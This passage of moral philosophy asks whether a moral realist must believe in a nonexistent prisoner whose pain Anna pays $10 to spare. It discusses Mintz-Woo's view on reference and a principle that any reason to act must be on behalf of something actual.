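Moral realists think at least one of them could be wrong. One realist might hold that pain matters only when someone feels it, so Anna wastes money that could have helped a real person. Another might hold that the prisoner's pain should count even though he doesn't exist. They disagree about a moral fact but agree that there is no prisoner, so a moral realist doesn't have to believe that he exists.

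The second realist has more to explain. Mintz-Woo (2018), in *On Parfit's Ontology*, argues that it is difficult for statements about reasons to be true unless they refer to objects in reality. A realist who believes in abstract objects could point to the prisoner's description, or to the moral facts themselves, but neither is in pain. Under the stricter principle in *Against Person Affecting Views*, any reason to act must be on behalf of something actual. The reason to create a happy person met that condition because not creating them is a loss to our world. The prisoner's pain is not a loss to our world, whether or not the machine spares him. Anna's preference is actual, and an anti-realist may say that her reason comes from it, but under this principle she would be paying the $10 on her own behalf.
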